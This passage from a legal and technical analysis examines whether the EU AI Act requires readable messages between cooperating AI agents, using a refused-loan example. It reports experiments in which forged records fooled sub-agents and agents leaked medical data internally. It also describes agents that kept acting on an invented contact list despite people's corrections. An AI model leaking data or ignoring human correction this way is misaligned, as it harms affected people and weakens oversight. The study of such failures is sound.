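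In *The accountability gap in the standard powering enterprise AI agents*, software engineer Duraphe criticises MCP for having no built-in standards for tracing or logging. The criticism is fair about logging but slightly harsh about tracing, because the July release settled which fields carry trace identifiers. Tools from different makers can now read them, although developers still have to choose to send them.

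Agent2Agent (A2A), the protocol for messages between agents, similarly leaves logging to the firms that use it. Under A2A's enterprise guidance, both sides should take part in tracing, pass identifiers on, and keep unnecessary sensitive information out of their messages. An optional extension adds a structured log. According to Google's *A2A Extensions*, this log lists each request an agent makes to a tool or another agent, and a second agent with the same extension can nest its own list inside the first. In the loan application, the log would show that the orchestrator called the document reader and then the scoring agent.

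### The refused loan in three logs

If the lender sends all its agents' traffic through a gateway and gives the application one trace identifier, an investigator's findings depend on the settings.

| Step | Edge log | Trace with default settings | Trace with message contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Instruction to document reader | The payslips and bank statement | Agent's name, version and starting time | The instruction and the documents |
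| 2. Income to case file | €2,060 | That a tool ran, and when | €2,060 |
| 3. Remark to orchestrator | Nothing | When the document reader finished | The remark about unpaid leave |
| 4. Request to scoring agent | Nothing | Agent's name, version and starting time | The summary without the remark |
| 5. Credit bureau's answer | €520 a month | That a tool ran, and when | €520 a month |
| 6. Score to policy checker | Nothing | When the scoring agent finished | The score and total repayments of €800 |
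| 7. Failed check | Only the refusal that follows | When the policy checker ran | 39% against a limit of 35% |

The default trace records every handoff but includes no explanation for any of them. In some ways it is less useful than the edge log, which at least contains the payslips and the income figure. A lender could truthfully say that it logs all communication between its agents and still be unable to find the remark.

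If logging of message contents is switched on, the investigator can see the omission. A hash chain over these entries would show that nobody edited the summary after the complaint, but it would not show that the omission caused the refusal.

Tracing tools can also discard the relevant case altogether. Many firms use them to monitor performance and keep only a sample of traces to save money. OpenTelemetry's conventions specify which details matter for choosing that sample. If the lender kept one trace in ten at random, it would have a 90% chance of losing the trace of this refusal. Firms that use these tools to monitor performance would need to change the settings before relying on the traces as a legal record.

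### What firms actually do

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), the most systematic survey of agent products, covers what developers disclosed about 30 prominent products as of the end of 2025. It draws on public documents and correspondence with the developers.

| Feature | Products out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Detailed traces of actions, with visible reasoning | 10 |
| Summarised reasoning without detailed tool traces | 6 |
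| No usage monitoring, or only a notice at the usage limit | 12 |
| Support for MCP | 20 |
| Support for A2A | 6, all of them enterprise platforms |

These figures describe what a product's users can see, and its developer may store much more. For many of the enterprise products, Staufer and colleagues couldn't tell whether customers could monitor individual runs. Only four of the 30 developers gave substantive comments on their entries. The index also excludes products built for a single field, so we can learn little from it about credit scoring.

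The gap between MCP and A2A suggests that firms have a common format for tool calls more often than for messages between agents. The shared tool-call format makes edge logs easier to build. But a product without A2A may still contain several agents, since agents inside one program can exchange messages without a protocol.

Product documentation shows that full traces are technically possible. Splunk, which sells monitoring software, describes a single trace that covers both agents in an A2A exchange. Openlayer, another vendor, says trace identifiers pass between agents automatically in such exchanges. Neither source shows how many customers use these features, or how many use them to store message contents.

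The recent paper *Agentic process evidence* describes the components of a logging system but doesn't report on any system in operation, and its sample logs are illustrations. Duraphe thinks most enterprises assume they could find out what an agent did and who authorised it, until an incident forces them to look. That is plausible, but it is one engineer's opinion. There seems to be no survey of how many firms log handoffs between agents, let alone how many do so in high-risk uses.

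### Personal data in the log

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits broad logging. Firms may process only the personal data they need for a purpose, and may keep it only as long as they need it. In February 2026 the Spanish data protection authority, the AEPD, published 71 pages of guidance on how this applies to agents. The guidance treats logs as both a safeguard and a risk, because they allow audits and deter abuse but can also be used for surveillance, leaked in a breach, or reused to train a firm's models.

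If the lender's log included message contents, it would hold payslips and a bank statement, possibly in several copies because one agent's output reappears in the next agent's input. The remark about unpaid leave is also sensitive. If it mentioned that the applicant had been ill, it would contain health data, which the GDPR protects more strictly.

Parts of the guidance nevertheless favour a broad log. To make personal data traceable, the AEPD recommends recording the information that agents process while reasoning, the sources they consult, and each service's inputs and outputs. To make a decision repeatable, it suggests recording the data passed between intermediate steps and the settings that control randomness. These recommendations are closer to Mahale's specification than anything in the AI Act. The law firm Linklaters cautions in its note on the guidance that such traceability depends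 on deliberate design.

The AEPD reconciles these aims partly by recommending where a firm should keep the contents. Suppose the lender uses one language model for loans, customer complaints and staff appraisals. If the model's own log stored every prompt, it would combine personal data from all three. The AEPD instead recommends that the shared component log only each request's origin and type. The contents go into a separate log for each activity, under that activity's rules. An investigator could still read the remark about unpaid leave in the lending log, and the firm would hold one fewer copy of it.

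Data-protection law can also override the AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs, so a lender can't defend an excessive log simply by citing that minimum. Article 12's vagueness about what to log adds to the problem, because a legal duty can justify processing personal data only as far as the duty extends. If Article 12 does not require the text of every handoff, a lender that stores it anyway needs another justification, such as a legitimate interest in investigating mistakes.

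### Redaction, hashes and tiered retention

The simplest way to reduce the risk is to remove or replace identifying details. The AEPD advises firms to pseudonymise log data (replace names with codes) and to collect only what they need for adequate traceability and security. The lender could remove the applicant's name, address and account number without making the trace less useful. More aggressive redaction could destroy the evidence. A filter that deleted anything about health or family might delete the reason for the unpaid leave, or the whole remark, and it would then look to the investigator as if the document reader had detected nothing.

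According to the law blog Inside Privacy, people's rights to request access, correction or erasure of their data can extend to logs. Correction is fairly easy. The lender can add an entry stating that the applicant's usual income is €2,600, while keeping the €2,060 that the policy checker used. Erasure is harder because deleting an entry breaks a simple hash chain.

The usual solution is to put only fingerprints in the chain and store the contents elsewhere. The lender can then delete a message while the chain remains valid. But someone can work out a predictable message from its fingerprint. If a message contained only a monthly income in whole euros, they could compute the fingerprints of every amount up to €10,000 and find the match almost instantly. Adding a long random number to each message before hashing prevents this, as long as the lender keeps the number secret and deletes it with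 the message.

After such a deletion, the chain still proves that a message existed, but nobody can read it. Kainan and Hershman see this as an advantage because their signed evidence would still identify the models, the tools, the accountable owner and the result after a firm had deleted the underlying logs. That evidence would be enough to find every application that a faulty model had handled, but not to discover what the orchestrator had left out of one of them.

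Under tiered retention, a firm deletes message contents early in most cases and later in the cases likely to matter. The AEPD recommends separate deadlines for different categories of data. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events* make this practical by letting a firm store inputs and outputs separately from the trace. The lender could keep identifiers, versions and fingerprints for several years, delete the contents of approved applications after six months, and keep the contents of refusals until the time for complaints had passed. If it refused an application on 10 January 2028 and an authority took up the complaint that September, the messages would still be available.

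### Trade secrets, lawsuits and cost

A full log can also expose the trade secrets of a firm or its vendor. The instructions at the top of an agent's input may contain scoring rules that took years to develop. Kainan and Hershman would let a firm leave session logs out of its evidence for customer-support cases if the logs contain another company's product secrets. In the loan application, a vendor could give the lender only a fingerprint of its agents' internal messages and keep the text. The vendor could later show the text to an authority, which could check it against the fingerprint, but someone would have to make sure the vendor kept the text until then.

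Firms also have a less respectable reason to log little: logs can be used against them in court. The remark at step 3 would help an applicant's lawyer because it shows that the lender's own system had the explanation and did not use it. Without the log, the applicant would have to argue from the payslips. But the lender might need the same log to prove that a disputed refusal was correct. Nannini and colleagues add that the EU's revised product liability rules make providers strictly liable for defective AI systems from late 2026. Those rules cover injury and damage to property or data, but not purely financial losses such as a refused loan, so they give a hospital's supplier more reason than a lender to keep evidence that its agents worked properly.

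No published figures seem to exist for what broad logging costs a firm. Storing text is cheap. The larger expenses are probably connecting every channel to the gateway, responding to access requests and securing a new store of sensitive data. A firm may also want software to check the logs, since its staff can't read them all. Kainan and Hershman suggest using a language model as a judge, which they describe as the most flexible and most expensive option. A lender could reduce the expense by having the judge read only refusals and using an ordinary program for simple checks, such as comparing incomes with payslips.

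## Whether the law in effect mandates legible channels

The EU AI Act never orders the lender to let people read what its agents send each other. It could still have that effect if the lender had no other way to meet the duties that the Act does impose. An argument for this conclusion can start from Article 12:

1. Logs must enable someone to identify situations in which a high-risk system presents a risk.
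2. In some multi-agent systems, these situations show only in the messages between agents.
3. A record that nobody can read does not enable anyone to identify them.
4. Those systems therefore need legible channels.

The conclusion is more plausible than a claim about all systems because it covers only some, but every step in the argument for it is too strong as stated.

### Whether the risk concerns the whole system

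Mahale's view that Article 12 serves system-level purposes counts against the first premise. Other provisions that use the same concept of risk support that view, because their measures all apply to a whole product. *The Law of Stop* (2026) quotes Article 26(5), under which a deployer with reason to think that a system presents a risk must inform the provider and the authority and "suspend the use of that system". Under Article 79, the authority can then order the firm to correct, withdraw or recall the system.

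This objection is only partly right. A manufacturer recalls a whole car even if the fault is in one brake hose, and a risky situation in the lender's system may likewise arise between two agents. The objection does establish that the lender must be able to notice that its system has become risky, which is a weaker requirement than being able to locate the fault.

The first premise also overstates the role of logs. Article 12 requires a system to be able to record events "relevant for" identifying risky situations, and an event can be relevant without being sufficient. The lender could learn from tests before launch that its orchestrator drops remarks about unpaid leave, and so identify the situation without logging any customer's messages. The logs have to help identify risks, alongside tests and complaints.

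### Harm that arises between agents

Evidence that testing models one at a time can miss dangers goes back at least to 2024. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) split harmful tasks into parts, giving the difficult but innocent parts to a well-behaved frontier model and the easy but malicious parts to a weaker, misaligned one. The vulnerable software that Nugteren mentions came from this kind of combination. That example does little to support the second premise, because someone who read the requests to the frontier model would have found nothing wrong, even though the finished program contained the flaw.

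In a newer experiment that is closer to the lender's system, Wang and Mannby (2026, *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*) planted forged records in a store of files and had two commercial coding products, Claude Code and Codex, answer questions from it. Each forgery contained two clues: it was older than the record it claimed to correct, and it lacked a reference line that every genuine record had. The orchestrator either read the files itself or sent a sub-agent to read them and report back. The table shows how often each arrangement gave the forged answer across 180 questions. The two products faced different forgeries, so their columns cannot be compared.

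| Who read the files | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| The orchestrator itself | 1 | 0 |
| A sub-agent using the same model as the orchestrator | 0 | 1 |
| A sub-agent using a cheaper model | 75 | 44 |
| The cheaper model, working alone | 136 | 58 |

Claude Code lets its users read the sub-agents' reports, so Wang and Mannby could see what went missing. When the orchestrator opened the forged file itself, it noticed the missing reference line every time. The cheaper sub-agent reported a problem of this kind in only 96 of 180 cases. The orchestrator then gave the wrong answer in 21 of those 96 cases and in 54 of the other 84. In the refused loan, a warning similarly disappeared between one agent and the next.

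Detecting this failure did not require readable reports from sub-agents, so it supports the argument less than it first seems to. Codex doesn't expose its sub-agents' reports, yet Wang and Mannby measured its failures by comparing its answers with the genuine records. They could also have anticipated the problem in either product by testing the cheaper model alone. The reports helped to explain the failures, but they were an unreliable guide even for that, because with another type of forgery, losing the warning did not make a wrong answer more likely.

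Shared files can spread a mistake without any message. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, written for the Australian government, describes four agents organising an event. One invented a list of 93 contacts, and another, asked to look the list up, created an empty file with a suitable name. The agents then treated the file as proof that the list existed and searched for the list for four days, while people repeatedly told them that there wasn't one. A log of messages would have missed the decisive event, the creation of the file, although the people watching knew without any log that something was wrong.

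This seems to be common. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examines 95 failed runs and finds a median of five recorded hops between an error's origin and its first symptom. Typically, an agent forms a false belief and sends it to another agent, and one of them acts on it. All 95 runs ended in a wrong output or no answer, so an edge log would have shown that each had failed, though often not why. However, because the sample includes only visible failures, it cannot show how many others go undetected.

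The best evidence for the second premise comes from research on privacy. In *AgentLeak*, El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah (2026) describe a scheduling agent that sent a patient an unobjectionable appointment confirmation after passing the patient's complete medical record to another agent that didn't need it. They ran 1,000 invented scenarios on five models. In 41.7% of 4,979 runs, the final output was clean but an internal message or shared memory contained data that the task did not require. In the financial scenarios, the figure was 44.9%. Among runs with any leak, about 60% had a clean output, so an audit of outputs would miss them. *AgentLeak* gives the share of violations missed as 41.7%, but that is a share of all runs.

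Here, sending the message is itself the harm, so comparing inputs with outputs does not reveal it. Protection of personal data is a fundamental right in the EU, and a system that routinely spreads medical records among its components could well present a risk in the Act's sense. But El Yagoubi and colleagues count all unnecessary internal sharing as a leak, even if no outsider sees the data, and the models they used are now old. A lender could also reduce the risk without reading the messages, by giving each agent access only to the data it needs.

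The second premise is therefore true only of a narrow class of risks, in which the exchange itself causes the harm. A lost remark about unpaid leave is usually not one of them, because the lender can find the discrepancy by comparing the case file with the payslips.

### Translating or replaying messages later

The third premise, that an unreadable record does not help identify risks, may be wrong. Article 12 does not require that a person identify them, and software may be able to use a record that people can't read.

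Decoders recover themes better than exact figures, which the lender can often check at either end anyway. They are therefore most promising for the privacy risks that an edge log misses, such as a message that mentions the applicant's health. Nobody has shown that a decoder would catch such leaks dependably in a working multi-agent system. Even in text, they are hard to detect automatically. El Yagoubi and colleagues found that 82% of the leaks they classified were paraphrases, which a search for set phrases would miss.

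The lender could also replay a suspicious case with a different message, but this would need more than an ordinary log. *AUDITA* (2026) lists three things that standard agent logs lack: agents' own citations of what they relied on, a record of their actions' effects, and the fixed seeds that make random choices repeatable. Replay is also slow, and someone has to suspect a case before replaying it, so it is better suited to investigating a complaint than to discovering a problem nobody has noticed.

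An unreadable record can therefore satisfy Article 12 if the provider has a tested way of extracting the relevant information from it. A provider that only hopes to decode its records later would be in a weak position, because the system must be able to log while it is in use.

### From a need to a design

Even a provider that accepted all three premises would have alternatives to legible channels. It could separate the agents' data so that the risk never arose, add a check at the end, or have a program inspect each message in transit. El Yagoubi and colleagues tested this kind of inspection in 120 scenarios. Masking unnecessary data in messages and memory reduced internal leaks from 31.5% to 2.4%, but the share of tasks completed fell from 78.6% to 73.9%. The program needed messages it could interpret, so text had a practical advantage there. Under the Act, the provider can decide whether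 that advantage is worth the loss of speed.

Under the Article 12 argument, a provider that chooses an unreadable channel must therefore be able to justify that choice by explaining how else it would identify the risks that arise there. If it cannot, it needs to change something, and making the channel legible will often be the easiest change.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a 2026 paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, reads the article more strictly. It calls ordinary logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors "conformance-insufficient" for high-risk work that people and AI systems do together. It argues that many serious failures come from confusion over who is doing what, and proposes that logs also record transfers of authority, checks by human overseers, attempts to repair mistakes, and who owned the final decision. Its examples are an invented hiring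 process and *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for its chatbot's wrong advice about fares.

The paper is about exchanges between people and AI systems, but much of its reasoning would also apply to agents that delegate to each other. Even then, its proposal would not require legible channels, because a log entry could record that the orchestrator delegated scoring to another agent, and on whose authority, without containing the summary the orchestrator sent. As a reading of Article 12, the proposal also shares a weakness with the broad readings that vendors favour, because it derives legal requirements from what would be useful in an investigation.

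### Interpreting logs and overseeing the system

Other articles of the Act come closer to requiring legibility because they mention people who have to understand something. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) quotes Article 13 as requiring high-risk systems to be transparent enough for deployers "to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". The article also requires the instructions for use to describe, where relevant, the mechanisms that allow deployers to collect, store and "interpret the logs".

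A provider selling a lending system that logged only key-value caches would struggle to write that part of the instructions. It could supply a decoder, which is arguably a mechanism for interpreting logs, but it would have to disclose that the decoder gets figures wrong. This requirement is the Act's clearest support for a log that people can understand, but it applies to whatever the log contains and does not settle whether the log must contain messages between agents.

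Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee the system effectively while it is in use. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) summarises what they must be able to do: understand the system's capacities and limits, stay alert to their own tendency to trust it, interpret its output correctly, override it, and stop it. Kainan and Hershman stress that this duty is separate from keeping a log.

Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, argues that Article 14 is a stronger basis than Article 12 for demanding records with meaningful content. The argument concerns yes-or-no questions about particular events, such as whether protected data left a controlled environment or whether a person could have intervened. Janssen claims that answering them requires a record that classifies events in legally relevant terms, for instance by marking a document as confidential, and shows how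 events relate, for instance that one message was derived from that document.

Janssen's main example has two agents in one firm. Agent A is allowed to read confidential documents about a pending deal, and agent B is allowed to send messages to the trading desk. The firm breaks the rules only if information from those documents reaches B's messages, and a plain list of permitted actions can't show whether it did. Such a list might satisfy part of Article 12, but it could not prove that anyone had been able to oversee the flow of confidential information.

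This argument is convincing, but its conclusion is conditional, and Janssen does not claim that Article 14 mandates any particular format. To conclude that the law requires legible channels, we would also have to show that Article 14 requires overseers to answer questions about what passes between agents. The list in Article 14 concentrates on the system and its output. A credit officer who sees the payslips next to the proposed refusal could notice the unpaid leave and override the decision without opening any of the agents' messages.

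Janssen's two features don't require readable messages either. Suppose agent A passes B a key-value cache, and the surrounding software labels it as derived from the deal room. A supervisor could then block the message to the trading desk without knowing what the cache contained. But everything A sent after reading the documents would carry the same label, including harmless remarks about scheduling. If the messages were text, someone could check whether they contained confidential information. Janssen also acknowledges that the approach doesn't capture a model's internal states, or summaries whose sources have been lost, unless the firm has added instruments to do so.

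*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* similarly recommends a human-readable wrapper around each handoff, stating the sender, the receiver, the task and the relevant context, so that reviewers could follow the work without inspecting the contents of each handoff. It also warns that even clear logs can leave reviewers unable to understand the system as a whole, so a lender that kept every message in plain English might still fall short of effective oversight.

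Janssen has designed an experiment to test how much any of this helps, but nobody has run it yet. Three panels of experts would answer the same questions, each using a different log. The first panel would use a plain action log, the second a log that also records how events relate, and the third a log that records both relations and legal categories. If the first panel did as well as the third, the theory would be wrong or trivial.

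### Investigating incidents and explaining decisions

Two further duties apply after something has gone wrong. Article 73(6) requires providers to investigate serious incidents, which include deaths, serious damage to property and breaches of fundamental-rights law. One mistaken refusal would not normally qualify, but a pattern of refusals that discriminated against parents might. Unreadable messages would make the investigation harder, but the article doesn't require it to succeed, and a replay may still reveal the cause.

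Article 86 gives people affected by certain high-risk decisions a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. Mahale points out that neither covers how the system produced its output, so the right does not extend to an inquiry into the agents. The deployer must provide the explanation, even if another firm built the system and knows far more about it.

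For the refused loan, the lender could write that its system assessed the application automatically, took a monthly income of €2,060 from the latest payslip, and found that repayments would be 39% of income against a limit of 35%. This explanation would probably satisfy Article 86. It draws only on steps 2 and 7, and the applicant would see the mistake at once. The missing remark at step 4 would add little. If a language model had instead made the final decision from a cache, the lender might not know the main elements of the decision. Article 86 therefore puts pressure on firms to make the basis of a decision legible, but much less pressure to do so for every exchange leading to it.

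### Whether Article 86 can operate yet

The text of the Act supports Mahale's view that Article 86 is already in force, although the logging duty is not. Holistic AI's *Article 113*, a copy of the amended provision on dates, does not list Chapter IX, which contains Articles 73 and 86, among the postponed parts. The law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte also says the general starting date is unchanged. The original Act delayed one class of high-risk systems together with "the corresponding obligations", a phrase the amended list of dates omits.

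This reading has two difficulties. Article 86 applies to decisions based on a *high-risk* system listed in Annex III, but the EU has delayed Section 1 of Chapter III, which contains both the rule that makes listed systems high-risk, Article 6(2), and the exemption for narrow procedural tasks. An applicant could reasonably answer that the list already exists, and that a system can be "listed in Annex III" before its provider's duties begin. But this would let people claim a right against a system before its deployer could invoke the exemption.

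The second difficulty is the grace period, which spares existing systems "any additional obligations", according to the amending regulation's preamble on EUR-Lex. Any system that refuses a loan in December 2026 is in service before December 2027. If the grace period covers the lender as a deployer, as the Act's broad term "operators" suggests, it would seem to exempt the lender from Article 86 along with the other obligations.

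*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that the practical reach of the Article 86 right depends on when the high-risk rules take effect, and a cautious lawyer would probably give an applicant the same advice today. Article 86 is formally in force, but it may apply to few or no systems before December 2027. The same doubts apply to Article 73(6). No court seems to have decided the matter.

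In the meantime, applicants already have rights under data-protection law. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided in February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice held that this law entitles people to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied in an automated credit assessment. The Court thought that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be intelligible enough. It suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how different data would have changed the result. The lender could do that by saying that an income of €2,600 would have led to approval, which again requires no messages.

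### Five designs compared

These provisions affect the lender differently depending on how its agents communicate. The table assumes that the high-risk duties have begun.

| Design | Does the AI Act in effect require a legible channel? | What the firm must be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| Free text | No, although the channel is usually legible anyway | Keep the text if it relies on the messages to identify a risk |
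| Fixed schema | No, but this is the easiest design to defend | Document the fields and deal with facts that don't fit them |
| Shared memory | Partly, for entries that a decision depends on | Show which version an agent read and where the entry came from |
| Latent vectors | No, but the burden of justification is heaviest | Identify risks, oversee the system and explain decisions by other means |
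| Agents of different firms | Yes, where the sending agent is itself a high-risk system | Interpret what the other firm's agent sends |

For shared memory, the requirement comes from the decision, not the channel. The lender needs to be able to read the €2,060 income figure because it is a main element of the refusal. The lender would have less reason to keep a readable copy of the document reader's working notes.

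A lender could lawfully let its own agents exchange latent vectors if it kept the payslips, used a readable rule for the final check, and regularly compared the two. The design becomes hard to defend if the inputs are gone, if the final decision also depends on vectors, or if the agents handle sensitive data that some of them don't need to see.

The law comes closest to mandating legible channels between agents of different firms. If a vendor sells the scoring agent as a high-risk system in its own right, the agent's message to the policy checker is that system's output, and Article 13 requires that the lender be able to interpret it. A vendor whose agent sent a vector would probably be in breach if the vendor supplied no way of interpreting it. This requirement covers the score but not messages inside the vendor's product. It also doesn't cover the applicant's personal assistant, which is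 probably not high-risk, but that agent will normally write text anyway because it doesn't know what model the lender uses.

### Merging the four agents into one model

Suppose the lender replaces its four agents with a single model that receives the payslips, the bank statement and the credit bureau's answer, and produces a refusal. The system no longer has messages between agents to log. If the law had required the lender to keep those messages legible, the lender would have escaped that requirement by making its system harder to inspect.

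Under the current Act, the lender would gain a little from the merger. Its technical documentation would be shorter because it would have fewer components to describe. It would not have to explain, as the draft international standard would otherwise require, why it had left certain handoffs out of its log. It would hold fewer copies of the applicant's data, and an applicant's lawyer would find no remark about unpaid leave in its files. But it would still have its main duties, which are to log events relevant to identifying risks, enable people to oversee the model, and explain its refusals. If the merger took place after December 2027, the design change would probably end any grace period the lender had.

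The merger would make some of those duties harder to meet. With four agents and a fixed rule, the lender can point to the income figure that decided the application. The merged model might have weighed the income in a way that nobody can state, and any reasoning it wrote out might not reflect how it reached the decision. The lender could still change the payslips and run the model again to see whether the low figure mattered, but it could no longer establish at what point the model had disregarded the unpaid leave.

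However, the less inspectable design could make fewer mistakes. In Wang and Mannby's experiment, the orchestrator gave the forged answer once in 180 attempts when it read the files itself, compared with 75 times when it relied on a cheaper sub-agent's report. A merged model would see all three payslips and might well notice that the latest one was unusual. The evidence on privacy is mixed. El Yagoubi and colleagues found that a single agent put unnecessary data into its final output in 43.2% of runs, compared with 27.2% for two agents, but the single agent had no internal messages that could leak more. Leaks in the output are easier to detect but also more likely to reach someone who shouldn't have the data.

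A strict duty to keep channels legible would therefore burden firms that divide the work into steps and exempt those that don't, regardless of which approach was safer. Regulators have good reason not to read such a duty into Article 12, and to concentrate instead on what a person can find out about a decision.

An authority could apply Article 14 to both designs in the same way. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* suggests inserting known errors into the cases that people review, and asking reviewers to reconstruct completed cases. The authority could have the lender add a hundred invented applications, each with a misleading latest payslip, and count how many wrongful refusals its credit officers caught and could explain. If they caught 80 with the four agents and 30 with the merged model, the lender would have trouble arguing that the merged model was under effective oversight,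 even though that model had no channel to log.
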